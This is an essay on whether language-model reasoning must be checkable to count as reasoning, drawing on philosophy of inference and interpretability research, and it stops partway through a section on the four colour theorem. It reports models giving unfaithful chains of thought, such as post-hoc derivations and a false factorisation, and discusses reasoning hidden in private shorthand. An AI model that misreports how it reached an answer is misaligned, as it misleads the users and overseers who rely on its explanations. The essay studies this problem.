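# Whether the reasoning of language models must be checkable step by step to count as reasoning

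## The question, and four things "checkable" can mean

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such programs. Many language models answer a hard question by first writing out a series of steps, like a student showing their working in an exam. People who study and build these models disagree about how much the steps matter. Some hold that an answer without steps that anyone could check is not the product of reasoning, however often such answers turn out right. Others hold that a model can reason without showing its reasoning, though showing it is useful. The disagreement is partly about what the word "reasoning" means, but it is also about what people want from reasoning, and so about how far to trust the explanation a model gives for its answer.

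### The terms

A language model reads and produces *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or other symbols. To produce one token, it runs all the text so far, including the user's question, through many arithmetic operations. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, puts the number at billions for every word the model writes (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). The program running the model then adds the new token to the text and repeats the process. This arithmetic is the *hidden computation*, which readers of the model's text don't see.

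*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the arrangement to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. In each interval they have time to read the board and add one word, so they can make progress only by leaving useful words for the next interval. The person represents the model, the words are the tokens, and the person's thinking during each interval is the hidden computation. Someone watching the board fill up may miss much of this thinking, because several mental calculations can lie behind one word and the words may be abbreviations that only the writer understands.

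Hidden computation can have intermediate steps. When Anthropic researchers asked a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that it formed a representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the model had relied on a step it never wrote. That question was easy for a 2024 model. More recently, according to the Russian business outlet Инк, OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer models increasingly solve hard tasks without a detailed written record.

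A *chain of thought* is the text a language model writes between the question and its final answer. "The written steps" means the same thing here. The phrase caught on in 2022 with a paper by Wei and colleagues, who got better answers from models by showing them a few worked solutions. They defined a chain of thought as a series of "intermediate natural language reasoning steps", which puts the disputed word into the definition. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out that Wei and colleagues expressly left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", but gave their paper a title in which chain-of-thought prompting "elicits reasoning". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it calls chains of thought "intermediate explanations". Whether they explain anything is one of the points at issue, so the term should not imply that they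 do.

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training. The model receives a problem and writes intermediate text followed by an answer. A separate program checks the answer, and the developers adjust the model to make texts that end in correct answers more likely. Typically, nothing in this procedure rewards a step for being correct. The name "reasoning model" therefore describes how a model was trained and doesn't establish whether it reasons.

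### Why the dispute is live

Strong results have not ended the argument, as Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* explains. Reasoning models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one of OpenAI's solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in a single attempt. Over the same period, a growing body of research cast doubt on the written steps. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that writing a chain of thought improves answers, but that the text is not necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model and much of it can be deleted without loss. She wants "the right answer for the right reason", because a model that is right for the wrong reasons is hard to trust where nobody can verify the result.

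Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the other side. He dismissed a prominent critical result from Apple researchers as a quirk of obsolete models, and he thinks it more productive to discuss what the models can do. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the unit distance proof had relied on outside software, he answered that OpenAI had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it. The magazine reports that the released text was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their models' raw chains of thought private.

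A mathematician can check that summary line by line, but it is not the text the model wrote. Whether that text reports the hidden computation is a separate question. So is whether the proof is correct, which mathematicians can settle from the proof alone. "You can check it" might refer to any of these, and a much smaller piece of mathematics is enough to show the difference between them.

### Four solvers and two numbers

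Suppose we want to know whether 391 is prime, meaning that only 1 and 391 divide it exactly. We can use the school method of trying each prime in turn, stopping at the square root of 391, because if a number splits into two factors, at least one is no larger than its square root. The square root of 391 is just under 20, so 19 is the last prime to try.

Suppose four solvers try to work out whether 391 is prime. Ann divides it by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, writes down the remainder each time, then finds that 17 goes in exactly 23 times and answers "No, it is 17 × 23." Ben says "no" at once and gives no reasons. Cora also says "no" at once, on a hunch, and writes a derivation just like Ann's afterwards because somebody wants to see her working. Dan writes that the digits of 391 add up to 12, so 3 divides it and it is not prime. His answer is right and his rule about 3 is valid, but the digits add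 up to 13.

All four are correct, but that alone is little evidence of how they got there. A solver who answered "no" to every number up to 400 would be right about four times in five.

Calling a solver's answer "checkable" can mean simply that it includes some written steps. Of the four solvers' answers, only Ben's is not checkable in this sense.

The question could also be whether a reader can judge the steps. A *checkable step* is a written step that a competent reader can judge right or wrong from what is on the page. A *sound step* is one that follows from what came before it. Dan's digit sum is checkable but not sound, and a reader can catch the mistake only because the step is checkable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists mathematics, logic puzzles and structured scientific questions as areas where people can verify a model's steps explicitly. In a medical diagnosis or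 a legal opinion, competent readers may disagree about whether a step holds.

Another question is whether the steps on the page are the ones that produced the answer. A *faithful explanation* correctly reports what produced the answer, whether or not its steps are sound. Dan's explanation is faithful even though it contains an error. Cora had her answer before any of the steps in her explanation, so it is unfaithful, although it contains no error. A reader couldn't tell this from the two pages and would give Cora's the higher mark.

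Finally, "checkable" can mean that someone can check the answer without seeing any steps. Ann's "17 × 23" takes one multiplication to confirm, with or without her working. 397 is prime, but a bare "yes" gives the checker nothing to multiply. Confirming it by the school method takes eight divisions, by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, which is as much work as answering the question in the first place. Ben's bare "no" about 391 is nearly as unhelpful, because the checker has to search for a factor and finds the first one at the seventh division. How checkable an answer is in this sense therefore depends on how much it contains. Kambhampati and colleagues rely entirely on this kind of checking. They argue that where people need to trust a model's solution, the trust should come from verifying the solution and not from reading the text that precedes it.

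| Solver, asked about 391 | Are there written steps? | Can a reader judge them? | Did they produce the answer? | Can one check the answer without them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: divides in turn, "17 × 23" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with one multiplication |
| Ben: "no" at once | No | Nothing to judge | Nothing to compare | Only by redoing the search |
| Cora: "no", then a tidy derivation | Yes | Yes, all sound | No | Only by redoing the search |
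| Dan: a false step, then "no" | Yes | Yes, one is false | Yes | Only by redoing the search |

Readers can judge steps, or ask whether they produced the answer, only if the steps are written down. Apart from that, each of the four properties can be present without the others. A solver who guesses that 397 is prime and then fills a page with dots has only written something down. If Cora guesses "yes" for 397 and then writes out the eight divisions, a reader can judge every line, but the lines did not produce her answer, and the answer alone is no easier to confirm. If a solver works through the same divisions in a private shorthand, the steps did produce the answer, but no one else can judge them. If Ben, asked about 391, writes only "17 × 23", anyone can check the answer even though he shows no working.

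Programs can easily use this kind of private shorthand. Levy and colleagues take the series 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which a fixed rule yields each number from the earlier ones. A program could instead write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, so long as it subtracts ten whenever it reads a number and adds ten whenever it writes one. The written numbers would still contain everything the program needs to continue the calculation, but a reader who took them at face value would misread every one.

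Cora has real counterparts as well. Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) describes an older case, in which answering too early led GPT-4 to a false step. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 said it was not and then gave 13 and 745 as its factors. The number is prime, and a reader can check by hand that 13 × 745 is 9685. When asked separately, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

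That model gave "yes" or "no" as its first token in about 96% of the test questions. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step, errors on the prime numbers fell to 10% or less, and reasoning models now routinely write before they answer. This has made Cora's habit rarer but hasn't ended it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports coherent-looking arguments for contradictory answers at rates of up to 13% in ordinary production models and 0.04% in one reasoning model.

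### Two claims about checkable steps

Two claims often appear together in this debate. The *constitutive claim* is that a process without checkable steps is not reasoning. The *value claim* is that reasoning is worth having because people can inspect its steps and find its errors.

Suppose Ben did Ann's seven divisions in his head before he spoke. Quanta Magazine describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion by linking intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. Ben's calculation fits this description, which doesn't require anyone to write down or read the steps. Anyone who accepts the description must therefore reject the constitutive claim.

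The value claim can survive this. Suppose Ann and Ben both wrongly answer "no" about 397 because they take 7 × 57 to be 397, when it is 399. Ann's page shows the mistake, so a colleague can find it in seconds, correct it and carry on from there. The colleague can establish that Ben's answer is wrong by doing eight divisions, but still won't know what went wrong or whether it will happen again. Someone who holds the value claim can consistently say that Ben reasoned but that his reasoning lacked what makes reasoning worth having, just as a clock shut in a drawer is still a clock even though nobody can read the time from it.

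The reverse combination is also coherent. A person could hold that something counts as reasoning only if its steps can be checked, but care about reasoning only because it tends to give right answers.

Some people deny that language models reason without defending the constitutive claim. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, surveys definitions of reasoning, finds that they centre on logic and system, and objects that nothing in how a language model works guarantees logically consistent output. The constitutive claim is about whether anyone can check a model's steps, whereas this objection is about what generates them, so it would apply even to a model whose every written step was legible and sound.

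The difference matters when a model answers as Ben does. If the constitutive claim is true, the model has not reasoned, however many answers it gets right, though that record may still be a good reason to rely on it. If only the value claim is true, the model may well have reasoned, but a user who suspects a mistake has no steps to check.

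## Whether being checkable is part of what reasoning is

When Ben says "no" about 391 and can't produce a single step, a colleague might say that he didn't reason at all. If that is a complaint about how little use his bare answer is, it belongs with the value claim. If the colleague means it as a description of what Ben did, it needs an argument. The most natural one goes like this:

1. To reason is to reach a conclusion because of the support that one's premises (the things one starts from) give it.
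2. Only steps open to inspection can show that somebody reached a conclusion in this way.
3. So without such steps there is no reasoning.

Few philosophers would dispute line 1 as a rough description, and it excludes some trains of thought. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, imagines a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but the man doesn't treat his fun as a reason to believe that there is suffering. When someone does treat one thought as a reason to believe another, philosophers call the transition an *inference*, and many of them use that word and "reasoning" interchangeably.

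Line 3 doesn't follow from line 2, because line 2 is about how we find out whether someone reasoned and line 3 is about whether they did. A fox may cross a garden at night even if nobody can later show that it did. Line 3 would follow if we added that a process isn't reasoning unless somebody could show that it is, but that is more or less the constitutive claim itself. The philosopher Paul Teller made a parallel point about mathematical proofs. He held that people know they have a proof by being able to survey it, but that this ability isn't what makes it a proof.

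Line 2 is doubtful too. Cora's page can be inspected, but it doesn't show how she reached her answer. Investigators can also find evidence of reasoning where there are no steps to inspect. *Inferential Transitions* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) describes an experiment in which people read a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. The experimenters then flashed "p" for a twentieth of a second, hidden between two other images so that nobody noticed it. This made the conclusion "q" easier to process. Flashing "q" did nothing comparable for "p", although the opening sentence had mentioned both. The participants had apparently followed the valid pattern and not the invalid one, without knowing that they had received a second premise.

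That is one experiment on very short arguments, so we can't infer much from it about long chains of thought. But the method is general. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". If changing a premise changes the conclusion in the way the new premise would warrant, that is some evidence that the conclusion depended on the premise, whether or not the model wrote out its steps.

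### A mathematician, a chess player and some apes

A mathematician who proves a theorem and then burns her notes has still reasoned, even if ten years later she believes the theorem but can't remember the proof. If reasoning required steps that somebody can inspect now, burning the notes would make it true that she had never reasoned. But burning them can't change what she did earlier. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, argues that a belief keeps its original basis until the person reconsiders the matter, even if they can't recall that basis.

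A defender could say that the steps only have to be open to inspection while the reasoning is under way. The mathematician did need her forty pages, since nobody can hold a proof of that length in mind. But Boghossian, following the philosopher Tyler Burge, holds that the pages and her memory only keep earlier results available for later use, and that the steps themselves justify the theorem. Someone with a better memory could do without the pages, and it would be odd to say that she was therefore not reasoning.

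A chess player is a harder case. She looks at the board, sees that giving up a knight wins, and plays the move in silence. She may have quickly run through her opponent's replies, or the move may have come to mind because the position resembled hundreds she had met before. Spectators could not tell which. Most people would say that she reasoned if she ran through the replies, but would hesitate if she recognised a pattern. The constitutive claim implies that she reasoned in neither case, because neither process left steps that anyone could inspect. Asking her afterwards may not reveal which process she used, since she might give a good line of play that had nothing to do with her choice.

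The Stoic Chrysippus is said to have described a dog that chases its quarry to a crossroads. The dog sniffs all but one of the roads the animal could have taken, finds no scent, and runs down the last road without sniffing it. Better evidence than this story comes from a task that the psychologist Josep Call gave to great apes in 2004, which Melis (2026) describes in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*. Each ape saw two empty cups. The experimenter then put food in one of them behind a screen, so the ape knew there was food but not which cup held it. After removing the screen, the experimenter showed the ape that one cup was empty. Many apes immediately chose the other cup without looking into either first, and control conditions tested whether a learned association could explain the choice.

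From the outside, this looks like the argument "it is in this cup or that one; it isn't in this one; so it is in that one". Researchers disagree about whether apes have anything like "or" and "not" in their heads. Apes may instead update something like a mental map of where food could be. Melis thinks the resemblance to human reasoning matters in both cases, since the ape accepts something it hasn't seen because of things it has seen. An ape can't state its steps in either case, so someone who accepts the constitutive claim must conclude that apes don't reason, however they solve the task.

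Someone who thinks reasoning must be checkable can maintain that view despite these cases by reserving the word "reasoning" for what people do in writing. But people ordinarily speak of working things out in their heads, so this would change the word's meaning, and the change needs a reason. The likely reason is that reasoning is more useful when it can be inspected, but that can be true even if some reasoning can't be inspected.

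### Checkable in principle

A more careful defender will say that reasoning only needs steps that someone could in principle check, even if nobody has written them down. How much this requirement excludes depends on what "in principle" means.

If "checkable" means that an observer with perfect instruments could follow what happened, then every physical process is checkable. Ben's silent divisions would pass this test, because they took place in his brain, and so would whatever went on in the chess player and the apes. But a coin toss would pass too, as would the gloomy man's slide from fun to suffering, and the observer would correctly report that neither involved reasoning. On this definition, only line 1 of the argument can distinguish reasoning from other processes.

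Being checkable might instead mean that the reasoner could set out the steps if asked. This excludes the apes, and also the mathematician once she has burned her notes and forgotten the proof. But it admits Cora, who can produce a flawless derivation on request even though it played no part in her answer. The test therefore seems to measure how well people can present reasons, rather than whether they used those reasons to reach their conclusions.

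On the most promising reading, the process itself must consist of steps, each of which a competent reader could judge right or wrong if somebody translated it into readable form. Ben meets this requirement, and so does a program that calculates in a private shorthand. A process without a chain of steps would fail it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, mention a possible example, a small model trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. Later studies suggest that it keeps track of the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate and sometimes conflicting rules whose results it combines. A reader could examine the rules one at a time without finding an argument that leads from one to the next.

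It is fair to ask whether a bag of heuristics can amount to reasoning. But a defender of the checkability requirement who asks this is now requiring the process to have a certain structure instead of requiring that it be open to inspection. The process would have that structure even if no one existed to read it.

### Why some steps must go unchecked

In 1895 Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and a mathematician by profession who also wrote on logic, published a short dialogue called "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument from Euclid and asks Achilles to make him accept the conclusion. The puzzle works just as well with Ann's page about 391:

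- (A) A number with a factor other than 1 and itself is not prime.
- (B) 391 has the factor 17.
- (Z) So 391 is not prime.

Suppose a reader accepts A and B but won't accept Z until Ann justifies the step. Ann adds (C), that if A and B are true, then Z is true. The reader accepts C too, but asks why Z should follow from A, B and C. Ann can add (D), that if A, B and C are true, then Z is true, and the reader can ask again. In Carroll's story, Achilles' notebook is nearly full by the end, and the Tortoise still hasn't had to accept the conclusion.

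The usual moral is that a rule for getting from premises to a conclusion can't just be one more premise. At some point the reasoner has to draw the conclusion. Writing out smaller steps helps when a reader has missed something, but it can't replace the reader's ability to go from one line to the next.

The constitutive claim can't require all reasoning to have been checked, because checking a step is itself reasoning. A colleague who checks Ann's page has to work out that 17 × 23 is 391 and see that it therefore isn't prime. If that counted as reasoning only after someone had checked it, a second colleague would have to check the first, a third would have to check the second, and so on without end, so nobody would ever have reasoned.

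The regress doesn't refute the weaker claim that all reasoning must be *checkable*, since reasoning can be checkable without ever being checked. But it does make checkability seem an odd requirement, because a check is worth something only if the checker can already tell a good step from a bad one without waiting for approval. Checking therefore depends on a prior ability to reason.

### What the main accounts of inference require

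In much recent work on inference, philosophers try to explain the word "because" in line 1. They want to know what distinguishes a thinker who believes the conclusion because of the premises from the gloomy man, who merely has one thought after another.

Boghossian's answer, which he first put forward in 2014, is the *taking condition*. A thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. Sometimes the taking is explicit, as when someone working on a proof asks what follows from a line, sees that q does, and accepts q. Usually inference is quick and involves no such moment, and Boghossian thinks the taking is then tacit. He compares it to knowing how to unlock a phone. People learn the procedure as explicit rules, which still guide them long after they have stopped thinking about them.

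Boghossian wants the condition because, when someone infers, the premises become her basis for the belief, the belief rests on good or bad reasons, and we can hold her responsible for having reasoned well or badly. He argues that this makes sense only if inferring is something she does, with an aim and with some control over it. On this view, blaming her for a bad inference is fair because she has that control, and she has it whether or not anyone else can follow her reasoning.

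*Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way 2016) argues that the condition is too demanding. If taking is a belief about support, then a child who has no concept of support can't infer anything. It is also unclear how such a belief could be reasonable. A detective who believes that the fingerprints on the weapon support the butler's guilt would normally have inferred this from something more general about fingerprints, and that inference would need a taking belief of its own. Even if the detective has the right belief, it must play some role in the inference. If it serves as a further premise, the detective needs another belief that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion, and so on without end, as Achilles does in Lewis Carroll's dialogue.

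In reply, Boghossian now holds that the basic takings are intuitions, which can justify a belief without needing justification themselves. He also thinks that a general state can guide someone without a further inference, as when a tennis player intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, answers that the player must also believe that the ball is coming to the left, and that getting from the intention and this belief to the stroke has exactly the form of an inference. Melis reports a more general worry that, whatever sort of attitude taking is, if its role is to support the inference, it seems to need support itself.

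Smithies adds the case of a toddler who hears the front door and says "Dada!", and of a dog in the same house that fetches a ball to play with. Both seem to know who has arrived, and it is hard to see how they could know it except by inference. In another case, an adult goes to bed wondering whether a friend will call off tomorrow's bike ride because of the forecast, and wakes up knowing that the friend will. Smithies answers the argument from responsibility by saying that we don't blame toddlers for their actions either, yet nobody concludes that toddlers never act for reasons. Taking a premise to support a conclusion doesn't reliably separate inference from association either. The gloomy man might wrongly take his fun to support a belief in the world's suffering, and this might trigger the belief that he is the King of Spain by mere association.

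The critics seem to be right, at least about toddlers and dogs. McHugh and Way keep a weaker condition, that a person who infers is *committed* to her premises supporting her conclusion, because her inference is defensible only if they do. Other people who find out how she reached her conclusion can criticise her if the premises don't support it, but she is committed whether or not anyone finds out. Boghossian and his critics disagree about what must happen in the thinker, but neither side requires steps that others can see.

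Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want an account that psychologists could use, and they drop the requirement that the thinker hold any view about her premises. In a *bare inferential transition*, a system goes from one mental state to another under three conditions:

- Both states have a structure like that of a sentence, with parts in a grammatical arrangement.
- The system's construction includes a rule whose "if" part fits the first state and whose "then" part fits the second, because of how the states are put together and not because of their subject matter.
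- Nothing else intervenes to cause the transition.

Someone who thinks "Bertha is a brown cow" may go on to think "Bertha is a cow". A rule that drops the adjective would produce this transition, and the same rule would lead from "This is a green door" to "This is a door". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum build the basic rules into the system to avoid Carroll's regress, in which a system that had to consult a statement of each rule would need another rule for applying that statement.

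They distinguish inference from association partly by how each can be changed. A person who learns that bananas are really red, and that an elaborate hoax had fooled everyone, will stop inferring from the fact that something is a banana that it is yellow. An association doesn't respond to such evidence, but it fades when a person repeatedly encounters one item without the other.

This account is strongly opposed to the constitutive claim, because it holds that an inference needn't be accessible even to the person who makes it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a logician who holds a theory on which *modus ponens*, the rule that leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", is invalid. Her mind may still follow that rule, so she will keep drawing conclusions by a step she would reject if someone showed it to her. A system can also have a rule but rarely act on it because other processes interfere,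 so even a very long record of its conclusions might not reveal that it infers.

The most permissive of the main accounts comes from Cameron Buckner, who asked how little a creature needs in order to infer. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) retell his example in *How LLMs Might Think*. Lions mostly leave giraffes alone, because a giraffe's kick can kill, but lions in one reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick. A lioness who sees a giraffe in the sand classes the scene with earlier ones like it, and attacks. For Buckner this can be an inference, although it uses neither sentence-like thoughts nor rules of logic, and an observer could check only her behaviour. It rests on a judgement of similarity flexible enough that she treats the same animal as dangerous in one place and as prey in another.

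Gottlieb and colleagues vary the example so that the sand is slightly too thin to hold the giraffe. The lioness can't see the difference and attacks, and the giraffe kicks her in the head. She still made an inference, though a bad one. They argue that bad reasoning also counts as reasoning on the other two accounts, since a thinker can take a premise to support something it doesn't, and a system can be built with a bad rule. So Dan also reasoned when he added up the digits of 391 wrongly. This also weakens Højer's objection that nothing in a language model guarantees logically consistent output, because none of these accounts requires such a guarantee for reasoning.

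### What philosophers conclude about language models

Millière and Buckner ask whether language models reason on each kind of account. If reasoning means revising some beliefs because of others that one holds as reasons, a model must have beliefs to reason, and philosophers disagree about whether any model does. If models have none, they don't reason. Boghossian, writing in 2018, before the current models existed, excluded machines on different grounds. He observed that we don't hold a machine responsible for its reasoning, but at most its designers, builders or users. Both arguments would apply even if a model's written steps were sound and legible.

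Models do better on the less demanding accounts. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, who trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to trace variables through short programs. A program might set a to 5, then b to a, then c to b, and the network would have to output the value of c. Early in training it relied on shallow shortcuts tied to particular content, but it later developed a method for following the chain whichever variables were involved. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on its internal states. This method is close to a bare inferential transition, but whether it is one depends on whether those states have a sentence-like structure, which remains open.

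This network was also trained for the purpose, and models trained on ordinary text are messier. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that such models can form a general mechanism for syllogisms (two-premise arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C"), but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when the valid conclusion is hard to believe. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition allows for such interference, so the interference wouldn't show that the model lacked the rule. On Buckner's own account, a model would need general, structure-sensitive procedures, not just memorised pairs of questions and answers. The overall verdict is that there is "increasingly suggestive" evidence that language models can meet the less demanding standards in principle, if not in practice.

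Gottlieb and colleagues argue instead that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. By their test, a transition from one thought to the next is probably an association if giving reasons has no effect on it and the only direct way to change it is to weaken it through repeated exposure or attach a reward or penalty to it. They think further training on text resembles weakening by exposure. A model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will lose the habit after reading enough text in which other words come next. They compare training on human ratings to reward and penalty, as when low scores teach a model to stop telling users that they have asked a stupid question. They leave aside the setting that makes the output more or less random because it doesn't act on any particular transition.

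The remaining method is conversation, which Gottlieb and colleagues admit is the hardest to classify. A user can tell a model that one of its premises was false and see it withdraw the conclusion. This looks like how a reasoner responds to evidence, but Gottlieb and colleagues hold that it isn't rational influence. Their argument depends on this claim, because it would fail if there were even one way to change a model's transitions by giving it reasons. They also cite 2023 work suggesting that transformers don't keep track of variables as a system with sentence-like thoughts would. The later result from Wu and colleagues counts against that, at least for a network trained on the right task. The case for "only association" therefore looks weaker than the case for suspending judgement.

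The two papers disagree, but neither makes its verdict depend on whether people can check a model's chain of thought. Millière and Buckner treat written steps as evidence of reasoning, but doubt that the evidence is reliable. They also point out that some problems need more successive steps than a model can carry out while computing a single token, and that writing things down lets it solve some that it otherwise couldn't. For those problems the writing may well be part of the reasoning, much as the mathematician needed her forty pages. But only the model has to be able to use the writing, so a private shorthand would work as well as English.

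### Answering for one's reasons, and being able to be wrong

The argument at the start of this discussion failed because it relied on confusing evidence of reasoning with reasoning itself. Two better defences of the checkability requirement avoid that mistake. In both, whether a process is reasoning depends partly on other people, or at least on a standard that other people could apply.

One argument that being checkable is part of reasoning comes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, mainly in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Suppose somebody trains a parrot to squawk "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot might be as reliable as a person, but it doesn't grasp that red things are coloured, that a thing which is red all over isn't green, or what would count for or against its squawk. A person who says "that's red" takes on a commitment that others may ask her to defend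 and may use as a reason for their own claims. Brandom thinks that something is a claim only because of its place in this practice of giving and asking for reasons. If so, a creature outside the practice has no claims to connect by reasoning.

This supports less checkability than it may seem to. The reasoner has to belong to the practice and generally be able to give reasons in a public language when asked, but she doesn't have to defend everything she says. Brandom allows that people are often entitled to a claim by default, until somebody has grounds to challenge it. Ben can divide in silence and still count as reasoning if he is the sort of person who can say "17 goes into it" when his colleague objects. The reason he gives need not be what led him to the answer, so Cora is as much a participant as Ann. Brandom's view therefore doesn't rule out reasoning behind a particular answer that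 arrived without steps.

This view also has the drawback of implying that toddlers and apes don't reason. Smithies accepts that adults challenge each other for reasons, and uses Burge's term *critical reasoning* for explicitly weighing whether reasons support a conclusion. But he regards this as one of several kinds of reasoning, and notes that people often make inferences without evaluating them first. Language models can plainly produce reasons on request. It is much less clear whether they take on commitments by doing so, and some people think being bound by one's stated reasons is what matters.

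The other defence starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation, with only his own impression to settle whether he has used the sign correctly. Whatever seems right to him will then be right, and Wittgenstein objects that this means we can't talk about "right" at all. He similarly remarks that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it.

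The same goes for reasoning. If Ben's only standard for whether 17 goes into 391 were that it seemed so to him, he could never make a mistake, and so he could never get it right. Reasoning needs a standard of correctness other than how things seem to the reasoner. This seems to be a real condition on reasoning, and it is probably the strongest argument for the constitutive claim. But meeting it doesn't require a record of the steps, because Ben's silent division is correct or incorrect as a matter of arithmetic, just as Ann's written division is.

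Saul Kripke defended a more demanding reading in 1982. On his interpretation of Wittgenstein, no fact about an individual considered alone settles which rule she is following, and we can speak of correct and incorrect steps only because a community compares its members' answers and mostly agrees. A reasoner must then give answers that others can compare with their own, often enough for them to accept that she can divide. After that, she can divide in her head. Wittgenstein asked whether anyone could learn to calculate in the head without ever having calculated aloud or on paper. His question is about how people acquire the ability, and even if the answer is no, people who have acquired it can still calculate silently.

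Other philosophers look for the standard in the system and its history. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum set Kripke's problem aside but offer a way to tell a mistake from a strange rule. If a knock on the head makes somebody go from two ordinary premises to "Bob Dylan is Jesus", the damaged tissue is the cause, and the person's rules of inference haven't changed.

Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could look for mistakes of this kind in a language model. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. The researchers examine the internal state that normally tracks whether the subject is singular or plural, and find that it registers "plural". They change only that state, to "singular", and the model then produces the correct verb. This would be evidence that the state misrepresented the subject, as long as there is an independent account of the state's function, typically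 based on what training selected it to do. The hidden computation would then have contained a mistake by a standard that doesn't depend on how anything seems to the model, but a reader of the model's text would have seen only the wrong verb.

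## The argument that reasoning is valuable because its errors can be located

A reader who sees only the wrong verb knows that the model made a mistake, but not where its reasoning went wrong. People who hold the value claim think this is the main problem with hidden reasoning, because when it fails, nobody can do much except ask again.

### Leibniz and Frege

In 1685 the philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote that people could correct their reasoning only by making it as tangible as mathematical reasoning, so that they could see a mistake at a glance. People who disagreed could then say "Let us calculate" and see who was right.

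Leibniz thought other subjects needed a simple test for mistakes, like those mathematicians had. In *The True Method*, an essay that probably dates from 1677, he says that many able people had offered proofs in physics, law, medicine and morality, but that "every step is slippery" in those subjects and nobody had a simple way to show who had made a mistake. Mathematicians can check that 1,677 × 365 is 612,105 by working on the symbols, without laying out 365 piles of 1,677 stones. One such check is *casting out nines*, which means adding up the digits of each number until a single digit is left. Here 1,677 gives 3 and 365 gives 5. Three times five is 15, which gives 6, and 612,105 also gives 6, so the product passes the test.

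But 612,150 would pass too, since it has the same digits in a different order. And when a product fails the test, we know there is a mistake but not which line contains it. To find the line we need the working, which Leibniz also wanted. Couturat (2012), in *The Logic of Leibniz*, a translation of a French study from 1901, quotes a note of about 1674 in which Leibniz describes an art of signs that makes reasoning leave "visible traces on paper" to be examined at leisure. If every subject had such signs, a fallacy would be as easy to spot as a slip in addition or a mistake in grammar. Leibniz compared the usual advice on careful thinking to telling someone crossing a bridge at night to walk in a straight line, and his own method to adding a parapet.

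Two centuries later, the German logician Gottlob Frege built part of what Leibniz had imagined. He wanted to know whether arithmetic follows from logic alone, so he needed chains of inference with no gaps that could hide an appeal to intuition. He found ordinary language too imprecise for this, and in his 1879 book *Begriffsschrift* he introduced a notation to replace it. The notation's first purpose was to test chains of inference and expose any presupposition that "tries to sneak in unnoticed", so that its origin could be investigated.

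Frege also distinguished how someone came to believe a proposition from how it can best be proved, and his notation was for the proof. For his purpose, Cora's derivation about 391 would serve as well as Ann's, although Cora wrote hers after she had answered. Readers can find a false line in a proof however its author reached the conclusion. But we can't use Cora's derivation to learn why she gets things wrong, because it isn't how she got her answer.

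### The argument in premises

We can put the argument like this:

1. Long reasoning usually goes wrong somewhere.
2. If its steps are visible, other people can find out where.
3. Once they have located an error, they can repair it and keep the rest.
4. People can only accept or reject an unexplained answer as a whole.
5. So reasoning with visible steps is worth more than an equally accurate source of unexplained answers.

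Line 4 is too strong, for a reason Leibniz himself gives. He says that if someone brings him a false theorem, he needn't examine the proof or even know it, because a calculation will reveal the error. We can also put the same question to several solvers and see whether they agree. We can still make the weaker claim that when a bare answer fails a test, there are no steps to repair, so the work has to start again.

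Line 3 also needs qualifying, because "the rest" can only mean the steps that don't depend on the error. If the third of fifty steps is wrong and every later step uses it, locating the error lets us keep only the first two steps.

### Kempe's proof and the eleven years

The four colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a stretch of border have different colours. Francis Guthrie suggested it in 1852, after colouring a map of the counties of England. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and other mathematicians praised it.

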